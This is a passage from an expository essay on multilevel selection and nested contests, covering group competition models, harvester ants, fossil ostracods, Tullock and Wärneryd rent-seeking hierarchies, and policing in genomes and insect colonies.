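This happens because groups cannot stay at the best mix. Defectors gain ground in every mixed group, including the most successful ones, and a copy of a group has the same problem. Nothing in the model turns defectors back into cooperators, so the only lasting source of cooperative groups is those that are still almost entirely cooperative, where cooperation declines most slowly. As these groups slowly lose cooperators, they pass through the best mix, where their payoff is above average and they multiply. They keep multiplying until their payoff falls back to the population's average. When λ is very large, that average is 0.5, the payoff of an all-cooperator group. A group's payoff returns to 0.5 when its share of cooperators has fallen to a third, so groups pile up there.

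Even unlimited competition between groups cannot undo the effect of competition inside them, a result known as the shadow of lower-level selection. In games of this form, if a group's average payoff is highest when a share x* of its members cooperate, the share of cooperators approaches 2x* − 1 as competition between groups grows stronger. An optimal share of 90% therefore leads to 80%, and an optimal share of one half leads to no cooperation. When the optimum is one half, a group of cooperators does no better than a group of defectors, so competition between groups cannot sustain cooperation. Cooney and Mori proved more generally that the population's long-run average payoff cannot exceed that of an all-cooperator group.

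When competition between groups is only moderately strong, a modest standard for cooperators can preserve more of a value than an ambitious one. Cooney and colleagues model people who can contribute different amounts of effort, where more effort helps the group up to a point but also makes shirking more tempting. Suppose a group's payoff per member is e(10 − e) when everyone contributes effort e. The ideal effort is 5, which would give a payoff of 25. But if λ = θ and defectors contribute nothing, cooperation collapses completely at a standard of 5, and the long-run payoff is zero. At a standard of 2.5, cooperation survives and the average payoff is 12.5.

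In all these models, a group's rate of copying depends only on its own members. Firms and armies often win or lose against a particular opponent, and leaving this out might have produced the shadow. Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, therefore had groups compete in pairs. The chance of winning depends on the make-up of both groups, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. They proved that defectors still take over if this competition is weak. Their simulations and conjectured formulas for strong competition agree with each other and suggest that the shadow remains, but they do not prove it.

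Their model gives a more hopeful result for the stag hunt, a game in which members do best by cooperating if most of their group cooperates and by defecting if most of it defects. Here any competition between groups, however weak, eventually leads to full cooperation, provided that some groups start out cooperative enough to stay so. Competition between groups therefore seems much better at spreading a restraint that already holds inside some groups than at sustaining one that members always gain by breaking. A law with penalties, or policing within an insect colony, can turn the second situation into the first.

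### Harvester ants and fossil crustaceans

Biologists have seldom measured competition at both levels in the wild. Cooney mentions the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus* as one example. In most places a single queen founds each nest, but in some populations two to more than fifty unrelated queens found one together.

Biologists collected 384 newly mated ant queens from two sites in San Diego County, California. At Lake Henshaw nearly all queens nest alone, while at Pine Valley most nest in groups. The queens spent 60 days in laboratory nests, alone, in pairs or in groups of six. Some groups of six came entirely from Pine Valley, and others included one queen from Lake Henshaw. Pine Valley queens survived about as well with an outsider among them as without one. The pattern was clearer when the biologists compared queens by behavior instead of origin. Queens that started fights outlived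 their tolerant nestmates, and in 15 of the 27 nests with fighting, the most aggressive queen was the last one alive. But groups with no aggressive queens lasted longer than groups with at least one.

A computer model based partly on these results simulated both types for 200 generations. An aggressive queen won 60% of her fights with tolerant ones, and colonies with more queens, up to six, were better at eliminating their neighbours. Tolerant queens started at 5% of the population and took over only when neighbouring colonies clashed often, either because nests were dense or because colonies ranged widely. In the field, colonies were indeed denser at Pine Valley than at Lake Henshaw, at 11.9 per hectare against 9.1, and they were more clustered.

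The density result fits the threshold in Cooney's models, since crowding strengthens competition between groups. But the evidence for the density result is thin. The laboratory nests never competed with one another, so the model only assumes that larger colonies have an advantage when nests compete. The field comparison covers one site of each kind, and the two sites could differ in many other ways.

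Fossils offer evidence on a much longer timescale. *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (Martins, Puckett and colleagues, 2018) covers 93 species of ostracods, tiny crustaceans with two-part shells, that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. In living relatives of these species, males have longer shells than females to make room for large sexual organs, including a muscular sperm pump. The difference between male and female shells is therefore a rough measure of how much males invested in competing to father offspring. This competition is probably between the males' sperm, since there is no sign that living male ostracods use their shells to fight or attract females.

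The estimated extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for species with the highest male investment and 0.06 for those with the lowest. These rates correspond to expected lifespans of 1.6 and 15.5 million years. The researchers compared 576 statistical models, some of which also accounted for how widespread a species was and which family it belonged to. Models in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received almost all the support. Data from a second set of rocks, in Alabama, gave similar results.

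In *For the Good of the Species*, Turchin interprets this as a clear case of selection at two levels. Males that invest more leave more offspring than their rivals, but species whose males invest too much are more likely to die out. He compares them to the Irish elk, whose males might all have been better off if they could have agreed on smaller antlers. He notes that Martins and colleagues do not mention multilevel selection. Their data show the difference between species but not the advantage to individual males, which biologists infer from the theory of sexual selection. The theory also allows for competition for mates to help a species by weeding out harmful mutations, and some laboratory experiments have found that it speeds up adaptation.

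Martins (2020), in *Shifts in sexual dimorphism across a mass extinction in ostracods*, later compared species from before and after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Species with very high male investment became rarer, as the earlier result would suggest, but so did those with very low investment. The move away from high investment came mainly from changes within surviving genera rather than from the loss of whole genera.

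Even on Turchin's reading, selection between species protected cooperation only by removing the high-investment species, on average after more than a million years. Males in those species kept competing in the meantime. Competition between groups can therefore raise the share of restrained groups without helping the members of an unrestrained one.

### Two weak mechanisms together

People often help strangers they will never meet again. One explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups and nearly always dealt with the same people repeatedly, so treating a new acquaintance well was a sensible habit. Another is that groups of helpful people defeated groups of selfish ones. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues tested both mechanisms in simulations in *Super-additive cooperation* (2024) and concluded that neither reliably produces cooperation alone, but the two together often do.

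Their simulated populations consist of 40 groups of 24 people, who play a simple game in pairs. Each player has an endowment of 1. One player gives the other any part of it, and the other can then give something back. Each gift doubles in value for the recipient, so both players end up with 2 if they give everything and with 1 if they give nothing. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for answering the partner's latest gift. Escalators give back more than they received where they can, so two of them playing together end up giving everything. De-escalators give back less, so two of them end up giving nothing.

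With repeated play and no competition between groups, generous escalators often spread but never last. Once everyone gives nearly the full amount, low gifts no longer occur, so how steeply a player would escalate from one hardly matters, and strategies drift at random. A very small change in how steeply players escalate can leave them unable to resist a type that Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous, which answers low gifts with higher ones and high gifts with lower ones. For example, an ambiguous player might give 0.3 after receiving nothing and 0.7 after receiving the full amount. Two such players settle at 0.5, whatever the opening gift. After a little drift, ambiguous players invade. De-escalators then displace them, and the population ends up giving very little.

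Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and neither did quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them. Cooperation lasted only when the researchers ruled out ambiguous strategies in advance. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Nash's policy of cooperating until the other player defects can keep both sides cooperating. But Efferson and colleagues show that such an equilibrium may exist and still not survive small random changes, at least where people can cooperate by degrees.

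In simulations where groups competed but people met only once, cooperation inside groups evolved only under a narrow set of conditions. The groups had to stay different from each other, which they did when 8 of the 24 people moved between groups in each generation, but not when 16 did. The group with more resources had to be very likely to win. People also had to move before playing the cooperation game. If they moved after playing it but before the groups competed, they took their gains from cooperation with them, sometimes to a rival group. Similarly, an engineer who learns careful habits at one firm takes them along when leaving for a competitor.

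Victories by cooperative groups can also weaken selection for cooperation. A cooperative group that defeats its neighbour replaces it with a copy of itself, and if groups stay where they are, its next opponent will be that copy. Because the two groups are equally cooperative, cooperation gives neither an advantage. How often groups fought in the past is therefore weak evidence of whether group selection occurred. One would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

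When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated play inside groups with competition between groups, cooperation often far exceeded the sum of what the two produced separately. This sometimes happened even when everyone started out selfish, two thirds of each group moved every generation, and winning groups kept competing against copies of themselves. Cooperation no longer needed an especially favorable set of assumptions, though it did not appear under every combination. Random mistakes in players' choices widened the range of conditions under which it emerged.

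The two mechanisms help each other because repeated play makes full cooperation a possible equilibrium, and competition between groups keeps the population from drifting away from it. A group that ambiguous players have begun to invade earns less, and a fully cooperative group may replace it before the decline spreads. Differences between groups accounted for only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies, so even fairly similar groups differed enough for this to work. Similarly, in the stag hunt, competition between groups only has to select among states that can already sustain themselves. The Price equation would still give a simple sum here, but studying each mechanism separately and adding the results would not predict their joint effect.

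Efferson and colleagues then had members of two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the same game, once per pair. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal work. Players knew only which group their partner came from. Those who moved second had to say in advance how much they would return for each possible gift, from zero to five kina, which showed how their returns depended on the gift.

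The 36 people who opened with a member of their own group gave much more than the 37 who opened with an outsider. Second movers tended to return more than they had received to partners from their own group and less to outsiders. Of the three sets of simulations, only the set that combined the mechanisms reliably predicted this pattern. This supports the joint explanation over the two simpler ones, but it is limited evidence about the distant past. Only two groups took part, and their members may have learned whom to trust from their parents and neighbours rather than inheriting a tendency to trust their own group. The findings may also transfer poorly to firms with contracts and courts, because the researchers deliberately chose a region where state institutions had little influence.

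Cooperation with outsiders was low, though not zero, in both the simulations and the experiment. In the simulations, dealings with outsiders contributed little to a player's success, so there was little selection for treating them well. This is a serious limitation when there are more than two levels. A treaty requires willingness to cooperate with foreigners, but competition between states might make citizens more generous only to one another.

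### Choosing teams instead of individuals

If competition between groups protects cooperation inside them, an institution might create such competition on purpose. In *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023), Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues propose doing this in research. Universities and funders now judge scientists mainly on individual records, such as first-author papers, citations and grants. These measures miss much of how scientists help or harm one another. In the paper's example, Amber and Kotrina apply for the same job. Amber has published six articles and won a major grant, but she is careless with data, exploits her students and writes poor reviews of other people's papers. Kotrina has published two articles, checks everything and makes her colleagues better at their work. A hiring committee that looks only at their records will choose Amber.

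Poultry breeders had the same problem, because the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop were often the ones that pecked and even killed the others. Breeding from the best layers could therefore lower the total, so breeders began to breed from every hen in the most productive coops instead. In one programme, mortality fell from 68% to 9% within a few generations, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that judging scientists partly by the success of their groups could likewise reward people who help colleagues, and make room for specialists such as statisticians and programmers, whose work mostly contributes to other people's results.

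Hens are an unusually favourable case, however. Every hen in a winning coop breeds, so a hen gains nothing by outdoing her coop-mates. The breeders have therefore removed selection inside the group as well as adding selection between groups. Scientists in a winning laboratory would still compete for the next promotion, and if twenty of them shared a prize, each would also be tempted to leave the work to the other nineteen. Unlike hens, scientists can also move between groups, and they often do, taking their skills and reputations with them. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, movement at the wrong time was enough to stop competition between groups from protecting cooperation.

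The choice of measure matters as much for teams as for individuals. Breeders counted eggs, which were what they wanted. Science is supposed to produce reliable knowledge, but if funders count a laboratory's publications, its members can all gain by exaggerating their results, and colleagues who might have exposed one another have a reason to keep quiet. Laboratories that compete as units may also become less willing to share data with other laboratories or review their papers fairly. Scientists already hold back data and delay rivals' papers when they compete as individuals, and they could do the same on behalf of a team.

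## Does another level of rivalry raise the total spent on fighting?

If universities judged scientists as teams, the scientists would still compete for money, but in two rounds. Each team would lobby for a larger share of the budget, and its members would then argue over how to divide it. Economists have found that two rounds of lobbying can waste less than one.

### The Tullock contest

In economics, a contest is a model in which rivals spend resources to win a prize or a share of it, and nobody gets the spending back. The best-known kind is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock was the first to study, in 1967. In this contest, a rival's share of the prize equals its share of total spending, so a region that pays for 30% of the lobbying over a subsidy gets 30% of the subsidy. The share can also be read as a 30% chance of getting the whole subsidy, and the results are the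 same if rivals care only about their average gain.

Let n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V. A rival that spends x, when everyone together spends X, ends up with

V × x/X − x

One more unit of spending raises the rival's share by (X − x)/X². The rival keeps spending until the extra share is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Since the rivals are identical, each spends X/n, and the equation gives

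X = V × (n − 1)/n

Two rivals therefore spend half the value of the prize in total, four spend three quarters, and a hundred spend 99%. With four, each spends 0.1875V to win 0.25V and keeps 0.0625V. If they all cut their spending by 90%, each would still win a quarter of the prize, but then any one of them could gain by spending more. The contest is a multipolar trap in which the rivals sacrifice whatever else they could have done with the money.

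The formula assumes that rivals choose their spending at the same time. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that if they move one after another and can see what earlier rivals spent, a few rivals can together spend almost as much as the prize is worth.

### Four agents in two pairs

*Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (Wärneryd 1997; journal version 1998) compares two ways of dividing public money. In a unified state, every locality lobbies one central government. In a federal hierarchy, regions first compete with one another, and the localities in each region then compete for what it has won. Wärneryd found that total spending on the competition is lower under the hierarchy.

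An example with four agents shows why. In a single contest for a prize worth V, they spend a total of 0.75V. If they are instead split into two pairs, the pairs first compete for shares of the prize, and the members of each pair then fight over their pair's share.

In the inner fight, the two members of a pair that has won an amount B each spend B/4 fighting over it. Each gets half of B, for a net gain of B/4. Each unit the pair wins is therefore worth only a quarter of a unit to each member.

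In the outer fight, each member acts as if the prize were worth V/4. Only a pair's total spending affects its share, so the outer fight works like a contest between two rivals for a prize of V/4, and the two pairs together spend half of that, or 0.125V. The inner fights add 0.5V, bringing the total to 0.625V, which is less than the four would spend in a single contest.

Members hold back in the outer fight partly because each would like the other to do the spending for a victory that benefits both. A leader who sets each pair's outward spending to maximize the pair's joint gain removes this free-riding. The leader still expects the inner fight to use up half of whatever the pair wins, so values the prize at V/2. Outer spending doubles to 0.25V, and the total returns to 0.75V. If each pair also stops fighting inside and shares its winnings equally, its leader values the prize at the full V.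 The pairs then together spend 0.5V, all of it against each other.

The variants with leaders or equal sharing are calculations made here from the standard model.

| Arrangement | Spent inside pairs | Spent between pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single contest among all four | – | – | 0.75V |
| Pairs fight inside, members contribute freely | 0.5V | 0.125V | 0.625V |
| Pairs fight inside, leaders set outward spending | 0.5V | 0.25V | 0.75V |
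| Pairs share equally, members contribute freely | 0 | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| Pairs share equally, leaders set outward spending | 0 | 0.5V | 0.5V |

Peace within pairs lowers the total spent on fighting but doubles the spending between pairs, whether or not the pairs have leaders. A pair also benefits from making peace while the other keeps fighting internally. It wins two thirds of the prize, because each unit it wins is worth twice as much to it as to the other pair. Competition between groups can therefore reward those that suppress their internal fights, and these groups then have more reason to fight one another.

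A third level need not raise the total either. Eight agents spend 0.875V in a single contest and about 0.69V in four competing pairs. If the pairs belong to two blocs that fight each other first, the total falls to 0.67V. But if leaders direct the outward spending of every pair and every bloc, the total is 0.875V again.

Dividing the agents into groups greatly reduces total spending only when the groups are small. A hundred agents spend 0.99V in a single contest and 0.98V in two groups of fifty, because fighting inside groups that large uses up almost all of V. In fifty pairs, they would spend about 0.75V.

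### Divisions, companies and new prizes

*Distributional conflict in organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2007) begins with the retailer Sears in the 1970s. Its purchasing staff told suppliers to overcharge Sears's stores and send part of the surplus to an account that the staff controlled. Store managers accused the purchasing staff of spending the money on themselves, while Sears's prices rose above its competitors' and customers lost interest.

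Inderst and colleagues point out that one must know how much infighting there would be without divisions before concluding from such cases, as many economists had, that divisions cause it. In their main model, a company with two divisions wastes less on infighting than one in which every unit lobbies headquarters directly. Divisions also help more when they are numerous and small. Suppose a company has three functions, such as manufacturing and sales, and ten products. In the Tullock version of their model, infighting consumes 91% of the contested money if the company has three functional divisions and 77% if it has ten product divisions. Large American companies such as DuPont and General Motors moved from functional to product divisions in the 1920s, but the model leaves out production and therefore most of the reasons a company might have for choosing a structure.

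The result can change if managers profit from the infighting below them. Inderst and colleagues consider division heads who receive gifts or bribes from subordinates seeking money. These heads fight hardest for large divisions, where there is the most lobbying, and a single contest can then be less wasteful than a hierarchy.

The outer contest reduces total spending on fighting if it replaces a fight of all against all, but increases it if it replaces secure ownership. Inderst and colleagues show that splitting a company with two equal divisions into two separate companies, each with its own secure income, reduces waste. In the example with four agents, two pairs that each own V/2 outright spend a total of 0.5V on fighting internally. If the pairs must also compete with each other for that money, the total rises to 0.625V.

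An outer contest may also add a prize that nobody was fighting over before. Suppose the two pairs keep their secure V/2 each but can now compete for a new prize, W. They spend 0.125W on winning it and 0.5W on dividing it, so total spending rises by 0.625W. States that compete for military dominance may be in this situation, since their companies were competing only for customers. Provinces that lobby for a road the government would have built anyway are instead competing for an existing prize.

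### Which fight comes first

In Wärneryd's model, the outer fight ends before the inner one begins. When members decide how much to spend against the other group, they know that winning a larger share will make their colleagues fight harder over it. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, let both fights happen at once, as they often do in federal states and companies. Each agent then takes the colleague's internal spending as given, so a unit won by the pair is worth half a unit to each member instead of a quarter. Outer spending is 0.25V and the total is 0.75V, the same as in a single contest. Members still free-ride, so the saving in Wärneryd's model requires the outer fight to come first as well as free-riding. Münster used this result to correct Wärneryd's claim that the timing makes no difference.

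Dasgupta and Gupta (2024), in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, compared all the possible orders, including one in which the members of each pair first fight to choose a champion. The champions then fight each other for the prize, which the winner doesn't have to share with a colleague. The contestants spend 0.25V on the inner fights and 0.5V on the outer one, so the total is again 0.75V. This order suits someone who wants as much effort as possible, such as the organizer of a sports tournament. A government that wants less lobbying should have the regions compete first.

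If the losers of a contest inside a group stay in the group, they may not fight very hard for it against other groups. *Contests Within and Between Groups* (Bhattacharya and Rampal, 2023) models this situation and tests the model in an experiment. In the model, everyone in the winning group gets something, but those who won the first round, inside the group, get more. First-round losers therefore put less effort into the second round, between groups. First-round winners can also end up with lower profits than the losers, in which case members may have little reason to enter the first round at all.

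No organizer sets the order of the fights in a war, so Dasgupta and Gupta let each pair's leader choose it. They assume that a pair loses everything if it settles its internal fight first while the other pair attacks. This rules out the order Chiang Kai-shek tried in the 1930s, when he fought the Chinese Communists before turning to the Japanese. Each leader can still choose to fight the other pair first or to fight on both fronts at once. The table gives each member's average gain as a percentage of the prize, with pair M's result first.

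| | Pair N fights outside first | Pair N fights on both fronts |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair M fights outside first** | 9.4, 9.4 | 5.6, 11.1 |
| **Pair M fights on both fronts** | 11.1, 5.6 | 6.3, 6.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both leaders choose to fight on both fronts. Their choices raise total spending from 0.625V to 0.75V and remove the saving that Wärneryd found. Groups may therefore need an agreement, or an authority above them, to get the benefit of the hierarchy.

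The result has been established for groups of two, but not for groups of every size. Dasgupta and Gupta's ranking relies on an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. Münster notes that with two groups of five, a simultaneous contest has no such equilibrium, because a member would do better to leave the fight between groups to the other four.

A divided group also does badly against a united one. A pair facing a single agent wins only 20% of the prize if its members fight the agent before fighting each other, and 33% if they do both at once. Each member still does slightly better by fighting the agent first, keeping 3.0% of the prize instead of 2.8%, because the two spend less fighting each other. Dasgupta and Gupta suggest that this is why coalitions stay united against a common enemy and split after victory, though the gain from staying united is very small in this example.

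Groups of different sizes disagree about whether the hierarchy is an improvement. Suppose a group of four faces a group of two, and the fight between the groups comes first. Total spending falls from 0.83V in a single contest to 0.6V, but the larger group's share of the prize falls from two thirds to one fifth, because its members free-ride more and expect to lose more when they fight each other. They would be better off in the single contest, even though it wastes more. Inderst and colleagues suggest that this effect may appear in a study of American companies by Rajan and others, which found that small divisions received money from large ones even when the small ones had worse investment opportunities. That finding fits the model, but it could have other explanations.

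Many real races also have more than two rounds. A rival that falls behind often stops trying, which keeps total spending below the value of the prize. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that this discouragement limits spending in some contests, such as best-of-seven series, but not in all. If a volatile environment keeps giving challengers a new chance to displace the leader, the rivals can together spend almost as much as the prize is worth.

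### When fighting takes time from work

In the models so far, agents could spend as much as they liked competing for a prize of fixed size. Münster also studied people who divide a limited amount of time between working, fighting their colleagues and fighting the other group. They fight over everything they have produced.

The result depends on how decisive each fight is, meaning how strongly a small advantage in effort affects the outcome. Chess is more decisive than backgammon because luck matters less in it. In a simple case of Münster's model, with two pairs and equally decisive fights within and between them, people spend 50% of their time fighting their partner, 25% fighting the other pair and 25% working. If the fight between pairs becomes twice as decisive, they spend 40% of their time on each fight and 20% on work.

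This is the group cohesion effect that psychologists and anthropologists have long reported, in which competition with outsiders makes people fight less among themselves. Here it arises without any loyalty or leadership, because fighting outsiders has become a better use of time. But total fighting rises from 75% to 80% of people's time. If all four belonged to one group, they would spend 75% of their time fighting, so adding a more decisive outer level raises the total even though it reduces fighting within groups.

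The effect also works in reverse. If the inner fight becomes half as decisive, people spend a third of their time on each fight and a third on work. They fight less overall but spend more time fighting the other pair. Neither effect appears in Münster's version with a fixed prize and unlimited spending, because people can then spend more on one fight without spending less on the other.

Münster's general rule is that dividing people into more groups reduces fighting if the inner fights are more decisive than the outer one, and increases it if they are less decisive. If they are equally decisive, the number of groups makes no difference. The rule also accounts for how much of the output is open to dispute at each level. Secure property rights between groups can reduce spending on the outer fight, just as an equal-pay rule can reduce spending on fights inside a group.

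People may even seek conflict with outsiders to avoid fighting among themselves. In *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, Münster and Staal (2011) analysed groups whose members divide their resources between production, internal conflict and external conflict. In equilibrium, they choose enough external conflict to avoid internal conflict. In an earlier version of the paper, members who decide separately typically end up with only one of the two kinds of conflict.

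### The nested tug-of-war

In 2007, the biologists H. Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler proposed a closely related model for insect colonies, the nested tug-of-war (Khan, 2007, *Group selection & the bugs*). In a basic tug-of-war, an animal's share of a resource depends on how much effort it puts into competing compared with the others, but that effort also makes the resource smaller (Barker, Barclay and Reeve, 2013, *Competition over Personal Resources Favors Contribution to Shared Resources in Human Groups*). In the nested version, each animal divides its energy between competing with other colonies for food and competing with its nestmates for a share of what the colony gets.

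In their model, animals put more energy into the outer contest when they are more closely related to their nestmates, and less when more closely related to the other colonies. They also put more into it when more colonies compete, but less when colonies are larger and their number stays the same. For example, under Münster's equations, unrelated animals with no other use for their energy would spend a third of it on the outer contest in two groups of two, 47% in ten groups of two, and 5% in two groups of ten.

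Among real insects, however, species with large colonies usually cooperate more. Reeve and Hölldobler propose that rich habitats may support both larger colonies and more of them, and that the effect of more competing colonies can outweigh the effect of colony size. Hölldobler told ASU News, in *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'*, that the model might apply equally well to other animal societies.

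The nested tug-of-war model cannot show whether another level of rivalry raises total fighting, because each animal in it has a fixed amount of energy and uses all of it to compete within its colony or against other colonies. Adding a level can change only how the animal divides that energy. Effort that looks like cooperation within the colony is also effort to take food from other colonies.

Barker and colleagues found that fighting inside a group can increase contributions to the common good. In their experiment, students in groups of four could keep money or put it in a fund that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Each dollar in the fund returned only 50 cents to the student who gave it, so in theory everyone should have kept their money. In another condition, students could also pay to take what others had kept, or to defend their own. Nobody could take money from the fund,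 which made giving to it more attractive, and students gave more. The pairs in Wärneryd's model have no such safe fund, because their members fight over everything the pair wins.

### What the spending leaves out

Total spending is a poor measure of harm because some of the effort may be useful. Research teams that compete for a grant, for example, may make discoveries. Dasgupta and Gupta note that someone who values the effort itself would choose the contest with the highest spending. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2008) reports an experiment in which competition between groups led members to contribute much more to a shared project, and average earnings rose.

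Harm can also grow while spending falls. A company that cuts two months of testing to beat a competitor spends less, but customers or bystanders who took no part in the race bear the loss. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes earlier models by economists of AI races in which developers give up safety to finish first. A Tullock contest includes the money developers spend on the race but not the safety they give up, so Wärneryd's saving is not evidence that a hierarchy protects safety or any other value.

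The omission is most serious for war. In the fixed-prize models, the prize survives the fight and the only loss is what the rivals spent. Real wars kill people who had no say in them and destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over. Suppose that each unit the two pairs spend fighting each other also destroys d units of something that belongs to others, and that leaders ignore this damage when they decide how much to spend. The total loss is then 0.75V + 0.25dV if there is also fighting within the pairs, and 0.5V + 0.5dV if there is not. Internal peace therefore makes the total loss larger when d is greater than 1. If members contribute freely to the outer fight, this happens only when d is greater than 3.

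## How do organisms and insect colonies suppress competition among their parts?

In the contest models, a pair whose members stop competing with each other wins more from a pair whose members still compete, but the models do not explain how the members stop. Biology offers several examples of how this happens. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) describes the major evolutionary transitions as events in which independent individuals joined to form a larger individual. Genes came to share a genome. One simple cell engulfed another, and the pair gave rise to the complex cells of plants and animals. Later, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members rarely breed.

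Parts that joined into a larger whole could still gain at one another's expense. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that each such transition therefore required suppressing selection among the parts.

### Frank's model of selfishness and policing

Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a simple model of the problem. Let z be the effort that a member puts into taking a larger share of its group's resources, and let z̄ be the group's average. The member's fitness is

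w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄)

The first factor is the member's share, and the second is what selfishness leaves for the group to divide. Selfishness settles at

z* = 1 − r

where r is a member's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. Suppose a member's selfishness is 1% above the norm. Its relatives tend to be more selfish too, so the group's average is higher by r%, and the member's share grows by only about (1 − r)%. Meanwhile the group's resources shrink by rz/(1 − z)%. The gain and the loss balance when z = 1 − r.

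In a group of clones, average relatedness (r) is 1 and nobody is selfish. In a group of ten unrelated members, r is 0.1, because each member is related only to itself. Selfishness is then 0.9, and the group keeps a tenth of its resources. Ten rivals in a Tullock contest also waste nine-tenths of the prize.

Frank then lets members invest in policing. A member that invests a loses a fraction ca of its fitness. If the group's average investment is ā, the group divides that proportion of its resources equally and prevents the same proportion of the damage:

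w = (1 − ca)[ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

Policing begins to spread when r < 1 − c. A small investment a in policing raises the group's average investment by ra, which saves ra(1 − r) of the group's resources. Selfishness has left the group with only r, so this saving is a proportional gain of a(1 − r). The gain exceeds the loss from policing, ca, when 1 − r is greater than c. Policing therefore spreads most easily among distant relatives, because they have the most selfishness to prevent. It spreads among ten unrelated members (r = 0.1) at any c below 0.9, but never among clones (r = 1).

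Policing can help a group without making its members less selfish. If competing doesn't directly harm the member doing it, members compete harder to overcome the policing. Suppose ten unrelated members all police at a level of 0.8. In Frank's equations, selfish effort rises from 0.9 to 3.2, but the group keeps 36% of its resources instead of 10%, before subtracting what policing uses up. If the policing suddenly stopped, that much effort would destroy everything the group had. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish that explodes when brought to the surface. If competing does harm the member doing it, strict policing can reduce selfishness by making competition not worth the effort.

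Small differences in strength also lead to large differences in policing. The strong do most of it because the same amount of policing uses up a smaller fraction of their resources.

Sometimes the benefit of punishing comes only later. In another of Frank's models, cooperators drive selfish members out of the group after a first round of interaction. This pays if

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

where c is now the cost of expelling others, d is the cost of cooperating and K is the weight of the second round. With no second round, K is zero and punishing never pays.

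### Fair division of chromosomes

Most animals carry two versions of each gene, one from each parent, and put only one in each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives both versions an equal chance, so a gene can spread only by helping the whole organism have more offspring. The biologist Egbert Leigh drew attention to this effect in 1971.

Some genes increase their own transmission at the organism's expense. Segregation Distorter, a set of linked genes in fruit flies, kills sperm that carry the rival chromosome, which also makes males less fertile. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly and found that genes suppressing Segregation Distorter were widespread, which helps to explain why it remains rare.

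Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members prevent a few from profiting at the others' expense. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this idea for genes that spread by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. A suppressor gene spreads if suppression harms the organism less than the distortion does. Weak distorters can escape suppression, but they do little harm, and selection tends to make them stronger until a suppressor can spread.

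The genes that gain from a distortion are also usually a small minority. Scott and West estimate that about 4% of genes in women would benefit from a surplus of daughters. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is about 4% of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause. The model assumes that a suppressor can eventually arise for every distorter, which may not always be true. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) describes selfish genes that may have persisted in natural populations for hundreds of thousands of years.

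### Starting from a single cell

An animal normally develops from one cell, so its cells are genetically almost identical. In Frank's model, relatedness (r) is then close to 1, and selfishness nearly disappears even without policing. A skin cell leaves no offspring of its own, but the body's eggs or sperm transmit the same genes.

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* instead forms a body from cells that feed separately and then gather, about 100,000 at a time, into a slug. The slug turns into a stalk topped with spores, and only the spores reproduce. Because the cells may come from different lineages, one lineage can gain by leaving others to form the stalk, and biologists have found strains that do so.

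Biologists disagree about how much suppression contributed to the major transitions. Leo Buss argued that early animals had to stop their cell lines from competing to become eggs or sperm, and did so by setting reproductive cells aside early in development. Maynard Smith replied that such competition was already rare because each animal started as a single cell. Jacobus Boomsma has more recently argued that suppression played almost no part in the origin of bodies or insect colonies. He argues that permanent worker castes arose in families where the mother had one mate for life. A daughter in such a family is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, so she loses nothing genetically by raising siblings instead.

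Bourke agrees with Boomsma about bodies, though he notes they were built from cells that had already suppressed selfish genes. He disagrees about colonies. A larva that becomes a worker lets a sister become a queen in her place, and she is less closely related to that sister's offspring than she would be to her own. Her interests therefore conflict with those of the rest of the colony even if her mother had only one mate. If Boomsma is right, policing helped preserve and enlarge these unions but did not create them.

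### Destroying other workers' eggs

Honeybee workers are much less closely related than the cells of a body, because a queen mates with about ten males and most of her daughters are half-sisters. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculate that 54% of workers would lay eggs if nothing stopped them. About 40% do in colonies that have lost their queen, where workers stop destroying each other's eggs, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% in colonies with a queen. When a queen is present, workers destroy 99% of the eggs that other workers lay, according to the University of Sussex, so a worker gains little by laying them.

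Workers that destroy other workers' eggs also benefit. By Frank's measure, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to another worker's sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of the queen's mates. If the queen has ten mates, the second figure is 0.3, so a worker that eats another worker's egg makes room for a closer relative. This advantage disappears if the queen has only one mate, because the figure is then 0.75.

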